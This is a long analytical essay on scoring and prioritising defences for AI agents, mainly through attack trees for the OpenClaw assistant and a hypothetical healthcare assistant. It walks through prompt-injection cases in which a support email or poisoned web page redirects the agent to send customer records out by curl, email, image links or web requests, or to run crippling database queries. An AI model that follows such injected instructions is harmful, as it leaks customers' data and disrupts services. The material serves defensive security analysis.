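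*AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) applies these metrics to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The target is a conventional control network, not an AI agent, and the team reconstructed it because the real configuration was never public. They set each vulnerability's likelihood to its exploitability score divided by the maximum score, then use the at-least-one formula to combine the likelihoods of all known vulnerabilities in a piece of software. The combined likelihood quickly approaches 100% as vulnerabilities are added. Software with 34 vulnerabilities at 10% each would get 97%, and one workstation in the study has 170 vulnerabilities.

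A machine's importance can depend heavily on which total is used. A database server has the highest expected impact on the machine itself, at 47.2, about twice the next highest figure of 23.2. (Both use CVSS and the average impact of each program's vulnerabilities.) But when the team set the likelihood of every exploit on that server to zero, the cumulative impact of a completed attack did not change, because the server is not on any path to the attacker's final goal. A company should use expected impact if it wants to protect the database for its own sake, and cumulative impact if it wants to prevent the blackout.

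The largest reduction came from securing a control-system device called simatic_hci_1. The same study also used Crow, a reinforcement-learning program from Lockheed Martin, to search for the single most likely attack sequence. That sequence targeted the same device, so it was the most important machine by both the total and the easiest-path measures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods used the same assumed network and Crow could use only techniques associated with the group blamed for the real attack.

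Crow's likelihood for the sequence, 0.457, is 0.77 cubed, with one factor for each of three effects of the same vulnerability on the same device. If one exploit produces all three effects, the likelihood should be 0.77. Counting the same vulnerability more than once lowers the score of a single path, but it makes the system look more exposed in a total over several paths.

### Several moderate paths

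An agent can be easy to compromise even if each individual attack on it usually fails. Suppose one agent has a single attack path that works 20% of the time, and another has ten independent paths that each work 10% of the time. The first agent is twice as risky by an easiest-path measure, but an attacker who tries every path once has a 20% chance of success against the first and a 65% chance against the second. This is the strongest reason for using a total, and it applies to the booking company because sending another email takes the attacker almost no effort.

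A total also rewards partial progress. For the booking agent, with a separate email for each path:

| Routes still open | Easiest path | Expected successes | At-least-one probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, image, shell | 10% | 0.24 | 22.2% |
| Email, image | 10% | 0.18 | 17.2% |
| Image, shell | 8% | 0.14 | 13.5% |
| Email only | 10% | 0.10 | 10% |

Disabling the shell lowers the probability that at least one attack succeeds by about a fifth. A team that closes one attack route per month can see the effect of each month's work in the figures.

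Manadhata and Wing also argue that developers can't know which path will be easiest next year, because they will release software with vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Removing an entry point protects against its future vulnerabilities as well as its known ones. This argument seems fairly strong for agents, because a new way of wording an injection can turn a difficult path into the easiest one without any change to the company's system.

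A total can also highlight a weakness that many paths use. In the 2025 study, Herttuainen and colleagues removed 14 vulnerabilities from their example network one at a time. Removing a vulnerability at an entry point reduced cumulative impact the most. The second largest drop came from removing one that was not an entry point but appeared on five arrows of the graph. Another entry point, a malicious website that a user might visit, mattered much less because it led to only one path.

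### Counting the same exposure twice

Unlike an easiest-path score, a total depends on how the analyst divides up the vectors. If the booking company's analyst lists HTML comments and zero-width characters separately, the three paths become six. With the same likelihoods as before, the expected number of successes doubles from 0.24 to 0.48 and the at-least-one probability rises from 22% to 39%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Howard's list for Windows had the same problem. According to Howard and colleagues, he first identified 17 attack vectors, and the later comparison of seven versions used 20. A team whose manager wants the total to fall has a reason to merge vectors or stop looking for new ones.

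One reply is that the choice of list should matter only when comparing scores based on different lists. If the company finds three new vectors, it can rescore last month's version of the agent with the new list and see whether the agent itself got better or worse. Manadhata and Wing's rule also helps, because two analysts who list the places where data enters a system should agree more often than two who list attack techniques. The booking agent's support inbox would count as one entry point, however many ways there are to hide text in a message.

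A more basic reply is to count the attacker's attempts. Someone who sends three emails makes three attempts, whether the analyst knows two places to hide text or twenty. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds shouldn't grow just because the analyst lists more hiding places. Counting attempts makes the total more meaningful, but the company has to estimate how many an attacker will make and whether a model that ignores one kind of hidden text would also ignore the next.

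Shared steps cause double counting even when everyone agrees on the list of attack paths. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (Enoch, Hong and colleagues, 2020) describes the number of attack paths as one measure of a network's security, where more paths mean less security. Its example network has three paths to a database. All three end at the database server, which an attacker can compromise with a probability of 0.44, and two start at the same host. Using the paper's probabilities for each machine, the most likely path has a 14.3% chance of success, and the probabilities of the three paths sum to 28.2%. The at-least-one formula gives 26.0% if the analyst treats the paths as independent.

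But if each machine is either compromised or not, with the same outcome for every path through it, the true chance is only 17.0%, which the analyst calculates by counting each machine once. The error can make a network with many paths through one well-defended server look worse than a network with fewer paths and weaker servers. This is likely to be common for agents, because so many attack paths depend on the same model following an injected instruction.

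### Small fixes and one open path

A falling total can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose an agent has one path that works half the time and 20 independent paths that each work 5% of the time. If each path is tried once, the expected number of successes is 1.5. A team that closes the 20 weaker paths lowers it to 0.5 and can truthfully report that exposure has fallen by two-thirds, but anyone who knows the remaining path still gets in on half of all attempts.

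The at-least-one probability is less misleading in this case. It falls from 82% to 50% and can't go lower while that path remains open, because it is never less than the largest single likelihood. Weighted counts have no minimum set by likelihood, so a team can keep lowering the count by removing minor entry points without making the best attack any harder.

The at-least-one probability has the opposite weakness, because it may fall only slightly when some of many paths are closed. With 40 independent paths at 10% each, the probability is 98.5%. Closing ten of them takes a lot of work and lowers it only to 95.8%, while the expected number of successes falls from 4 to 3. Both figures are right, since an attacker who needs only one success and has time to try every path is barely worse off, but a company that suffers separate harm from each success can expect a quarter less harm.

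## How do the two measures score the same agent?

An agent can score as dangerous on both the easiest path and the total, yet a repair may improve only one of the two scores. Van hamme and colleagues use MATRA, the framework behind the booking example, to score one agent before and after specific controls. Their published scores are based on the easiest path. They also recommend looking at the full attack surface but give no formula or score for it, so comparing the two measures requires calculating a total from the same attack tree.

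The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer. In the case study, the booking company is a solo developer, who uses the chat app Telegram to give the agent daily instructions, such as checking the latest sign-ups or deploying a fix. Besides answering support email, the agent can run shell commands through a tool called exec, control a browser, edit files, send messages and search its long-term memory. It uses exec to run a database program that queries the live customer database, and the files it can access include the database password. Sandboxing, which runs some of the agent's tools inside an isolated container, is off by default.

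### From a diagram to a rating

MATRA has four stages:

1. **System analysis.** The team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and lists the assets worth protecting. The OpenClaw case has seven, including the database, the login credentials and the platform's customers, whom an attacker could phish by sending messages through the agent.
2. **Impact assessment.** The people responsible for the business rate the harm if each asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This produces nine impact scenarios. Eight are High, and the poisoning of the agent's memory is Moderate. The team also picks the threat sources that have a motive and a way in. Here these are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents that involve no attacker.
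3. **Attack trees.** The team breaks each scenario into objectives, each objective into techniques, and each technique into vectors that exist in this system. Every scenario in the case has two objectives. For an attack, the first is always redirecting the model. The second is getting data out, taking an unauthorized action or using up resources, depending on the harm.
4. **Risk quantification.** The team rates the vectors, combines the ratings into a likelihood for the scenario, and combines that with the impact.

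All the ratings are Low, Moderate or High. To rate a vector, the team first compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires. The result is the capability fit:

| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

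The team then combines the fit with the residual success likelihood, which is how likely the vector is to succeed with the existing controls in place:

| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

As the bottom-left cell shows, even a strong control lowers a vector's rating only to Moderate when the attacker has all the skill the vector requires.

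An objective takes the rating of its highest-rated vector, and the scenario takes the rating of its lowest-rated objective. These are the usual rules of taking the easiest path at an OR and the minimum at an AND. A final matrix combines likelihood with impact, which amounts to numbering the levels of each from 1 to 3 and multiplying. The possible scores are therefore 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, from Very Low to Very High. A High-impact scenario can score only 3, 6 or 9, so even the best controls cannot bring its score below 3.

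In MATRA, "weakest link" can refer to the weakest point in the defence or the weakest point in the attack. The first is the attacker's easiest path, found by taking the highest-scoring vector. The second is the hardest step the attacker has to complete, found by taking the lowest-scoring objective. A report that says only that email is "the weakest link" could therefore mean that email needs urgent work or that email is where the attack will probably fail.

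### Customer data theft stays at 9

The main scenario is the theft by support email described earlier, but with four ways to send the records out instead of three. The agent can send them with curl, a standard data-transfer program, which it runs through exec. It can also email them, put them in the address of an image that Telegram loads automatically, or put them in an ordinary link that the developer would have to click.

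With the default settings, both objectives are High and the impact is High, so the risk is 9. The developer then turns on the container sandbox with networking disabled. (OpenClaw's documentation gives "none" as the default network setting for this kind of sandbox, so turning it on produces the configuration in the study.) The residual success likelihood of curl falls to Low because a program inside the container can no longer reach the internet.

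The score is still 9. The email tool and the part of the agent that posts to Telegram both run outside the container, so both routes keep a High residual success likelihood. The link stays at Moderate because the developer might not click it.

This result depends on the agent still being able to query the database from inside a container with no network. Van hamme and colleagues assume that it can, since the database tool would otherwise be useless. The developer would have to make this possible, perhaps by giving the container a local connection to a database on the same machine. If the database is on another machine and nobody has provided access to it, the sandbox blocks the query. The attacker could then steal only the data the agent already had, and the score of 9 would be too high.

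Reducing the risk to 3 requires two more controls: a list of permitted email recipients, and an output sanitisation filter that removes or rewrites web addresses containing encoded data before a message reaches Telegram. With both in place, every route for sending data out is Low, so the second objective is Low. Redirecting the model remains High because the agent is supposed to read customer emails.

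### The 3 applies to one kind of attacker

The two likelihood tables limit what that 3 can mean. A vector with low residual success is rated Low only if the attacker's capability fit is Moderate or Low. The malicious customer has low capability, so every way out must require at least moderate skill. But if email and the image link both required high skill, the customer's fit would be Low for both, neither could be rated above Moderate, and the customer's score could not have reached 9 with the sandbox on. If the published scores follow the tables, at least one of the two must therefore require exactly moderate skill.

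The study also lists a competitor with moderate capability who targets the customer database by email or through poisoned web pages. The route requires moderate skill, so the competitor's capability is rated a High fit. The same route with the same control is therefore rated Moderate for the competitor, and the theft scores 6. The published score of 3 applies to a malicious customer, and a company that quotes it without saying so would understate its risk.

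The difference comes entirely from the fit, which the team assigns by judgement, and would arise even if the controls worked equally well against the competitor. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that MATRA relies on expert judgement for its likelihoods. They try to limit this problem with a coarse scale and a separate rating for each vector that others can inspect, and they suggest adding results from security tests or operating logs. The coarse scale makes disagreements less frequent but increases their effect, since moving one rating by one level can double the score.

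### The database cases

In another scenario, the competitor tries to take the booking platform offline. The developer asks the agent to research something on the web, and a page contains an instruction to run an extremely resource-intensive database query. The example query pairs every booking with every other booking, so 10,000 bookings produce 100 million rows. The web application and the payment system use the same database, so both stop working.

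Both objectives are High by default, and the risk is 9. Three database controls limit the damage. A timeout stops queries that run too long, a check estimates the resources a query will use before it runs, and a cap limits the number of simultaneous connections. The study rates the remaining chance of success as Low for each kind of resource-heavy query, which lowers the risk to 3.

This score of 3 is harder to accept than the 3 for data theft. The competitor's capability is moderate, so the tables give Low only if every kind of query on the list requires high skill. The list includes full table scans, which read every row, and a one-line query can cause one. If that takes only moderate skill, the fit is High, the vector stays at Moderate despite the timeout, and the risk is 6.

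The remaining scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent writes a query that omits the payment condition. The query also cancels paid bookings, customers receive false notices, and the payment system tries to refund those customers. The two objectives are a mistake by the model and a database that lets the mistake take effect.

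An accident has no attacker whose capability can be rated, so the study replaces capability fit with inherent likelihood, which is how often such a mistake would happen anyway. In the second table, a Moderate fit and High residual success combine to give High, but for an accident the combined rating cannot exceed the inherent likelihood. The model's mistake therefore stays at Moderate, even though no control reduces it. The second objective is High because the database permits any change. The scenario takes the lower of the two ratings, Moderate, and scores 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database reduces the second objective to Low and the score to 3.

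The study rates the accident's impact inconsistently, though. Its impact matrix rates accidental damage to the database's integrity as Moderate and deliberate damage as High, but its final scores use High for both. With the matrix's Moderate rating, the accident would score 4 instead of 6, and read-only access would lower that to 2. Read-only access would still be worth having, but a team comparing scenarios might reasonably deal with something else first.

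Sandboxing does not change the score in either database case, because the agent still needs access to the database to do its work.

### A total for the same four routes

Calculating total exposure requires replacing the ratings with numbers. *strideSEA* (2025), a method for security evaluation, does this by giving each likelihood level a value and calculating upward through an attack tree. Its Moderate level means an attack is as likely to happen as not.

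Below, High means a 0.8 chance that a way out works once the email has redirected the model, Moderate means 0.4 and Low means 0.1. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any test of OpenClaw.

| | Default | Sandbox | Sandbox, email list and output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Email | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Image link | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Clicked link | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
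| **Largest value** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| **At-least-one probability** | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.344 |
| **MATRA's published score** | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The at-least-one row assumes that the attacker tries every route and that the routes succeed or fail independently. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) makes the same assumptions, with every step attempted simultaneously and only once, and calls independence standard. Independence is convenient to assume, but it may not hold for two routes that depend on the same output filter.

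The largest value rises and falls with MATRA's score. It doesn't change when the developer turns on the sandbox, and it falls sharply when the developer adds the last two controls. The sandbox closes the curl route, but as with the shell in the earlier example, the benefit appears in the largest value only once the other routes are closed. If the developer later turned off the sandbox and kept the other two controls, curl would bring the largest value back to 0.8 and the risk to 9.

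Turning on the sandbox lowers the sum by a quarter, from 2.8 to 2.1. An attacker who tries all four routes now succeeds through an average of 2.1 of them, instead of 2.8. But stealing the same records more than once adds little harm, so in this scenario the sum considerably overstates the sandbox's usefulness.

The probability that at least one route succeeds falls from 99.5% to 97.8%. By this measure, which counts every route, as well as by the easiest path, the sandbox alone does almost nothing to prevent the theft. The sum differs from the easiest path because it rewards partial repairs that the easiest path ignores.

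After all three controls, each route, including the easiest path, works only 10% of the time, and MATRA gives the scenario the lowest possible score for a High-impact harm. Yet the at-least-one probability is much higher, because an attacker who tries all four routes gets the records out about a third of the time. If the routes were not independent, that figure could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. A developer who reads "Low" as "one in ten" could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly four.

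The figures so far assume that the model has already been redirected. MATRA rates that step High in every configuration, so it also gets a probability of 0.8 here. With that step included, if one email tells the model to try every route, the chance of a theft is 80% by default, 78% with the sandbox and 28% with all the controls. The chance of a theft through the easiest single path is 64%, 64% and 8%, respectively.

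### How much depends on the invented numbers

Experts who estimate such probabilities often give wide ranges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives baseline estimates for each stage of an attack that steals and encrypts data for ransom. For the stage in which the attacker gets malicious code to run, the most likely value is 50%, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 20% to 90%. The range for getting data out is narrower, from 70% to 90%. These estimates can't replace the illustrative probabilities because they describe a different kind of attack, but they are a good reason to vary the illustrative probabilities and see how the results change.

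The finding about the sandbox still holds if High means 0.6 instead of 0.8. The chance that at least one route works is then 96% by default and 91% with the sandbox. The figure for the fully protected agent is much less stable. It is 8% if Low means 0.02 and 59% if Low means 0.2. MATRA would give the agent a 3 in both cases, because its scale has no level below Low.

A team that doesn't want to invent probabilities can report how many routes have each residual rating. By default, the agent has three High routes out and one Moderate. With the sandbox, it has two High, one Moderate and one Low. With everything in place, it has four Low. This tally shows progress that the single score hides, and it doesn't require assumptions about how the routes combine. However, the developer can't use it to determine whether four Low routes are acceptable.

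Van hamme and colleagues say that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. Suppose an agent has three independent ways to send data out, each rated Moderate, and redirecting the model is rated High. MATRA rates the scenario Moderate and scores it 6, the same as if there were only one such route. If each route has a 0.4 probability of working, the chance that at least one works is 78%, about the same as for a single High route, which would score 9. The researchers say that the full attack surface view partly addresses this, and they leave a formal way of combining uncertain ratings to future work.

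The rule can also overestimate risk, because taking the minimum overstates the chance of completing several independent steps. Every scenario in this case has only two objectives and several have many vectors, so underestimation is probably the larger concern here.

The measures differ less when a control affects every vector equally. With the same illustrative values for the three expensive queries, the database controls reduce the largest value from 0.8 to 0.1, the sum from 2.4 to 0.3, and the at-least-one probability from 99% to 27%. All three fall substantially, though 27% is again well above what "Low" might suggest.

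### Routes that the calculation leaves out

However the four routes are combined, the score omits any fifth route. OpenClaw's *collection and exfiltration*, part of the project's threat model, describes one in which an injection makes the agent send data to an attacker's server through web_fetch, a tool that requests web pages. The existing protection blocks requests to internal networks but allows any external address, so the project rates the remaining risk as High.

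The calculation correctly omits web_fetch, which the study does not list among the tools enabled in its deployment. If the developer later enables it outside the container, with a likelihood of 0.8, and keeps all three controls, that one setting returns the largest value to 0.8 and the easiest-path score from 3 to 9. The sum rises from 0.4 to 1.2, and the at-least-one probability rises from 34% to 87%.

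The browser is a harder case because it is part of the deployment. Van hamme and colleagues say that it runs outside the container, so sandboxing doesn't close its routes for sending data out. The email list doesn't restrict the browser, and the output filter only checks messages on their way to the chat, so neither would obviously stop the agent from opening a web address with customer records written into it. The 3 for customer data theft looks too low unless something else limits where the browser can go. OpenClaw lists a sandboxed browser as an option for its container setup, which could close this route if the browser's network access is also restricted.

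A total for the whole agent would have to include far more than ways of sending data out. In *A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sort 190 security advisories filed against OpenClaw by the part of the system affected and the kind of trust violated. An advisory may not be a working vector in a given deployment, which may have installed the fix or never used the affected feature. Someone has to check each advisory before counting it, because even very unlikely vectors can add up to a large total.

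Developers can also use incident reports to look for gaps in an attack tree. MITRE (2026), which maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated critical OpenClaw incidents reported by security researchers and matched them to techniques in the catalogue. A developer can check whether each chain of steps in such a record appears in the tree. This check can only find routes that someone has already reported.

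Any tree can miss routes, but Van hamme and colleagues argue that its structure makes it easy to see where a missing route belongs. Once someone knows about web_fetch, for example, the team can add it under sending data out with a tool and see which scenarios to score again. Placing missing routes is easier with one agent, and the study covers only one. If OpenClaw passed work to a second agent with its own email account, it might pass on the injected instruction too, and the developer would need to add paths that cross from one agent to the other.

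## Which mitigations does each measure put first?

A control is worth as much as it takes off the score, and the measures can put very different values on the same control. Suppose a control lowers the likelihood of one path from p to q and leaves the other paths alone. Its worth is then:

- under the easiest-path measure, nothing if another path is at least as likely as p, and otherwise p minus either q or the next most likely path, whichever is larger;
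- under the sum, p − q, whatever the other paths look like;
- under the at-least-one probability, p − q times the chance that all the other paths fail, provided the paths are independent.

A control can make one attack path much less likely to succeed and still barely change the probability that at least one path succeeds. This happens when another path is almost certain to succeed, because the chance that all the other paths fail is then close to zero.

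### Controls on parallel routes

Vectors are parallel when they are alternatives at an OR node, like OpenClaw's four ways of sending data out. The illustrative likelihoods are again 80% for curl, email and the image link, and 40% for the clicked link. Each control lowers the likelihood of every route it covers to 10%. The sandbox covers curl, the email list covers email, and the output filter covers both links.

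| Controls in place | Easiest path | Sum | At-least-one probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.995 |
| Sandbox | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.978 |
| Email list | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.978 |
| Output filter | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.968 |
| Email list and output filter | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.854 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.344 |

Under the sum, the output filter comes first because it lowers the total by 1.0, while the other two controls lower it by 0.7 each. These amounts don't depend on the order of installation, because no two controls affect the same route.

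The easiest-path measure does not rank the controls. Three routes are tied at 0.8, so adding only one or two controls leaves the score unchanged. Whichever control is added third gets credit for the whole drop of 0.7. A developer who judged each control by its effect on the score when added would conclude that the first two were a waste and the third was excellent. It makes more sense to value the three together, or to give each a third of the credit.

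The at-least-one probability behaves much like the easiest path here. Installing the sandbox first lowers that probability by 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.017, while installing it last lowers it by 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.51. The reduction is about thirty times as large when the sandbox goes in last because the other routes no longer work reliably.

### Steps that every path shares

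Every theft in this tree requires the agent to read other customers' records, whichever way the records leave. The developer could limit what the agent can read, for example by having it handle support mail through a database account that can read only the bookings of the customer who wrote. If an attacker still gets around this limit one time in ten, each path becomes a tenth as likely, so the easiest path falls from 0.8 to 0.08 and the sum from 2.8 to 0.28.

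The probability that at least one route succeeds falls to about 10% if the limit either holds or fails for the whole attack, but only to 25% if the attacker gets a separate chance to beat it on each route. In both cases, the limit does better on all three measures than the sandbox, the email list and the output filter combined.

All three measures give the same reduction for a control on a shared step, because the control multiplies every path's likelihood by the same factor. The record limit multiplies each likelihood by 0.1, which cuts the largest likelihood and the sum by 90%. It cuts the at-least-one probability by 90% too, if the shared step succeeds or fails once for all the paths. Reductions differ for controls on parallel vectors, such as the sandbox, which takes nothing off the largest likelihood, 25% off the sum and 2% off the at-least-one probability.

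The measures agree on the size of that improvement, but they can still rank mitigations differently. Suppose a detector makes the model 20% less likely to follow hidden text. It lowers the easiest-path measure by 0.16 and the at-least-one probability by 0.2, far more than the sandbox alone does. But it lowers the sum by only 0.56, so the sandbox still ranks first by that measure. When a team adds up routes, a strong control on one route can rank above a weak control on a shared step.

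A set of vectors is a cut if blocking all of them stops every path, and the smallest or cheapest such set is a minimum cut. In this tree, the support email is a cut by itself, and so is the agent's access to other customers' records. The four ways out form a cut only together. Completely blocking any cut brings all three measures to zero, and blocking anything less leaves at least one path open.

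A small cut also depends less on the analyst having found every route. In the earlier example, enabling web_fetch outside the container raised the at-least-one probability from 34% to 87% despite the three route controls. With the record limit instead, the same mistake leaves the probability at about 10%, because the attacker still has to get the records before sending them anywhere. However, if the developer's other sessions use an account that can read the whole database, a poisoned web page in one of those sessions would bypass the limit.

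### What a fixed budget buys

The obvious way to spend limited time is to rank the controls by benefit per day of work and implement them in that order. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the email list takes one day, the sandbox two, the output filter three and the record limit five. Each day of work then reduces the sum by 0.70 for the email list, 0.50 for the record limit, 0.35 for the sandbox and 0.33 for the output filter.

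With five days available, the developer following this ranking starts with the email list, which takes one day. The remaining four days are too few for the record limit, so the developer adds the sandbox instead. That leaves two days, which are too few for the output filter. The sum ends at 1.4 and the easiest path at 0.8. Spending all five days on the record limit would have brought the sum to 0.28 and the easiest path to 0.08. The ranking fails here because the controls can't be split, so a quick control ranked first can use up time that a better one needs.

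A different problem arises when controls are valuable only together. Suppose the record limit is impossible because support staff rely on the agent to search the whole database. Under the easiest path, every remaining control then has a benefit per day of zero, so the ranking doesn't favor starting any of them. Yet implementing all three takes six days and lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1. Five days of work leaves the score at 0.8, although it can bring the sum down to 1.1. A manager who reviewed progress after the email list and the sandbox would see that the at-least-one probability had fallen from 99.5% to 90%, and could easily cancel the last three days of work, which would have lowered it to 34%.

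When controls overlap, scoring them separately overstates their combined benefit. If having a person approve each outgoing email would lower that route from 0.8 to 0.1, just as the email list does, each control gets a separate benefit of 0.7. But once one is in place, the other can lower the route by at most the remaining 0.1. Recalculating the benefits after adding each control corrects for this overlap. It doesn't help with controls that have no benefit until the whole set is in place, so a team using the easiest path has to compare complete sets of controls. Four controls have only 16 combinations, which a spreadsheet can handle.

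### Hardening a healthcare assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) compares portfolios of this kind for a hypothetical assistant that answers patients' and clinicians' questions, looks up health records and calls outside tools such as translators. It uses attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with possible controls attached to the steps they affect. Each step gets the CVSS exploitability score of a comparable published software flaw. The score multiplies ratings for how remotely an attacker can act, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. The maximum is 3.89, for a simple attack over the network that needs neither a login nor a user's help.

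The study takes the highest score at an OR and the lowest at an AND, so it uses an easiest-path measure. It divides each path into preconditions and execution. For prompt injection, an attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model and then has to write an injection that works. The first stage has five alternatives:

- malware on the user's machine (3.89);
- a hijacked login (2.84);
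- a malicious user (2.84);
- interception of the web session (2.22);
- a stolen access key (2.07).

Nagaraja and Bahsi describe three strategies: harden the preconditions first, put guardrails on the execution first, or do both. They test the first strategy in two versions, so the results for prompt injection cover four portfolios. Each control has a cost level from 1 to 4, and the table gives the range within each portfolio.

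| Portfolio | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
| Harden the easiest precondition | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on execution | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Both | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

Tying each session to a known device lowers the malware route's score from 3.89 to 1.62, but the path score falls only to 2.84 because the hijacked login and the malicious user become the easiest routes. Those two are tied, so fixing only one of them next would not lower the path score further. Hardening all five preconditions also lowers the execution score, because an injection counts as complex in the model when most of the ways to set it up are complex.

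The last row contains the study's main advice about spending. Adding human approval for high-impact actions, at cost level 4, lowers the execution score to 1.62 but does not change the path score. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this "double-paying" and consider the framework's ability to expose such purchases a strength. By the same reasoning, their second portfolio contains another example. Strong login checks already lower the hijacked login's score to 1.23, below the 1.62 that sets the path score, so the short-lived session tokens that come with them, at cost level 2, do not improve the path score.

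Whether the approval is wasted depends on the choice to take the minimum at an AND. If the outcome of each stage depends partly on independent chance, a reviewer who stops half the bad actions halves the risk, however hard the earlier stages were for the attacker. The study still recommends the approval as a safeguard for governance and failures. But a hospital that dropped it because of the 1.62 figure would be removing a safeguard for patients on the basis of a modelling choice.

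For orchestration errors, in which the attacker manipulates the software that assigns tasks to the model and its tools, every portfolio except the first reaches 1.62. Hardening all the preconditions is enough to reach this value, and so is using the execution controls alone. The cost levels can't be used to choose between them, because they are ordered ratings for individual controls, with no total for each portfolio. Dividing the improvement by the cost would therefore give a meaningless number, although the study's goal is to find the largest reduction per unit of cost.

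Even the most expensive portfolio of prompt-injection controls would not change the score for the attacker's overall goal, interfering with medical procedures. Prompt injection is one of five alternative routes to that goal. Before any controls, four of the five score 3.89, including session mismanagement, orchestration errors and model tampering. Under the study's rule for alternatives, the overall score stays at 3.89 until the hospital has treated all four.

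The goal of disrupting access to health records is a better target for mitigation. All seven branches of that goal depend on the same group of preconditions, and only two of those, poor authentication and interfaces that accept unlimited requests, score 3.89. Given the published scores and the minimum rule, lowering both to 2.84 or less would bring every branch to 2.84 or less, without a separate control for each branch. This change is the healthcare equivalent of the record limit.

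Adding alerts, logs or regular replacement of access keys doesn't change the score in Nagaraja and Bahsi's framework, because these controls don't make it harder for a single attack to succeed. They note that the controls can reduce the resulting damage. These controls also don't change any other measure based only on the likelihood that an attack succeeds, whether it uses the easiest path or a total.

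### Strength, coverage and the best portfolio

A team could avoid these calculations by choosing the strongest controls, or those that affect the most steps. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) compares both shortcuts with an exact solution on seven attack graphs. The graphs cover conventional systems, not AI agents, and include a ransomware campaign, theft of payment cards from shops and an attack on a Kubernetes cluster, which runs many software containers. The paper mainly tests whether language models can choose defences well, but the comparison also shows the errors that a simple ranking can produce.

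They score risk by the easiest path, multiplying the likelihoods of its steps. A step without a control always succeeds. With a control, it succeeds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on how effective the control is thought to be and how confident the assessor is. The strategies then work as follows:

- Greedy takes the most effective controls first, until the budget runs out.
- Coverage takes the controls that affect the most steps first, regardless of how effective they are.
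- Optimal finds the portfolio with the lowest risk that the budget allows.

Because uncontrolled steps always succeed, a path with no control on it has a likelihood of 1. One such path keeps the total risk at 1 whatever the defender does elsewhere. The defender therefore has to find a cut first, and the strength of the controls matters only after that. So Greedy can fail badly, since the strongest controls may all be on the same path. Coverage can also fail, because many steps may belong to a few paths, and because a control that weakly affects ten steps may do less than one that makes a single shared step very hard.

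In a small example from the paper, an attacker can reach a database by three routes through a router or a workstation, or by one direct route, and the budget covers two of four controls. Two of the controls each cut the attacker's chance of success on the steps they protect to a tenth of its original value. Greedy selection would include both. The best pair combines one of them with a control that cuts the chance only to four-tenths, because the weaker control is in a more useful position.

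Malacaria and Zhang ran the strategies at up to four budget levels, which gave 27 combinations of graph and budget. The optimal portfolio had the lowest risk every time, as it must by definition, while Greedy and Coverage performed inconsistently across graphs. They plot the risks but don't list the values, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

It does give numbers for a different comparison, in which four language models rated every portfolio from 1 to 6 without knowing which method had produced it. Optimal averaged 4.82, Coverage 3.91 and Greedy 3.55. At the tightest budget the models rated Greedy well above Coverage, 4.21 to 3.14, but at the three larger budgets they rated Coverage higher. This would make sense if a team with little money should buy stronger controls and a team with more should spread its controls, but the models' opinions are weak evidence. At the most generous budget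 they rated Coverage slightly above Optimal, although Optimal had the lowest risk. Their ratings also tracked the calculated risk much less closely on the largest graphs than on the smallest.

When raters could not see the graph or the names of the controls, Greedy's average rose to 5.42, the highest of all, while Optimal's fell to 4.31 and Coverage's to 2.93. To someone who sees only a list of controls and their strengths, the strongest controls look like the best choice. A company choosing from a vendor's feature list has much the same information and cannot tell when two excellent products protect the same route.

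Finding the exact optimum is feasible on fairly large systems. The ransomware graph has 37 controls, which gives about 137 billion combinations before the budget rules any out. Malacaria and Zhang use a solver that turns likelihoods into lengths, as in the shortest-path calculation described earlier, and then solves for the controls and the attacker's best path together. They report that it typically solves 20,000-node graphs in under four minutes.

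The result is optimal only for the chosen measure and the assumed likelihoods, which the researchers say nobody can validate against real outcomes. The choice of measure doesn't matter for one of the seven graphs, a software supply-chain attack, because it has a single path of 13 steps. The easiest path, the sum and the at-least-one probability are therefore the same number. On the Kubernetes graph, which has 44 paths, a defender minimizing the sum might well choose different mitigations.

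### Breaking a required combination

Some well-known rules for agents specify a cut without using likelihoods. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises users to avoid the combination described earlier of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The data theft requires all three, so completely removing any one blocks every path to it, including those nobody has thought of.

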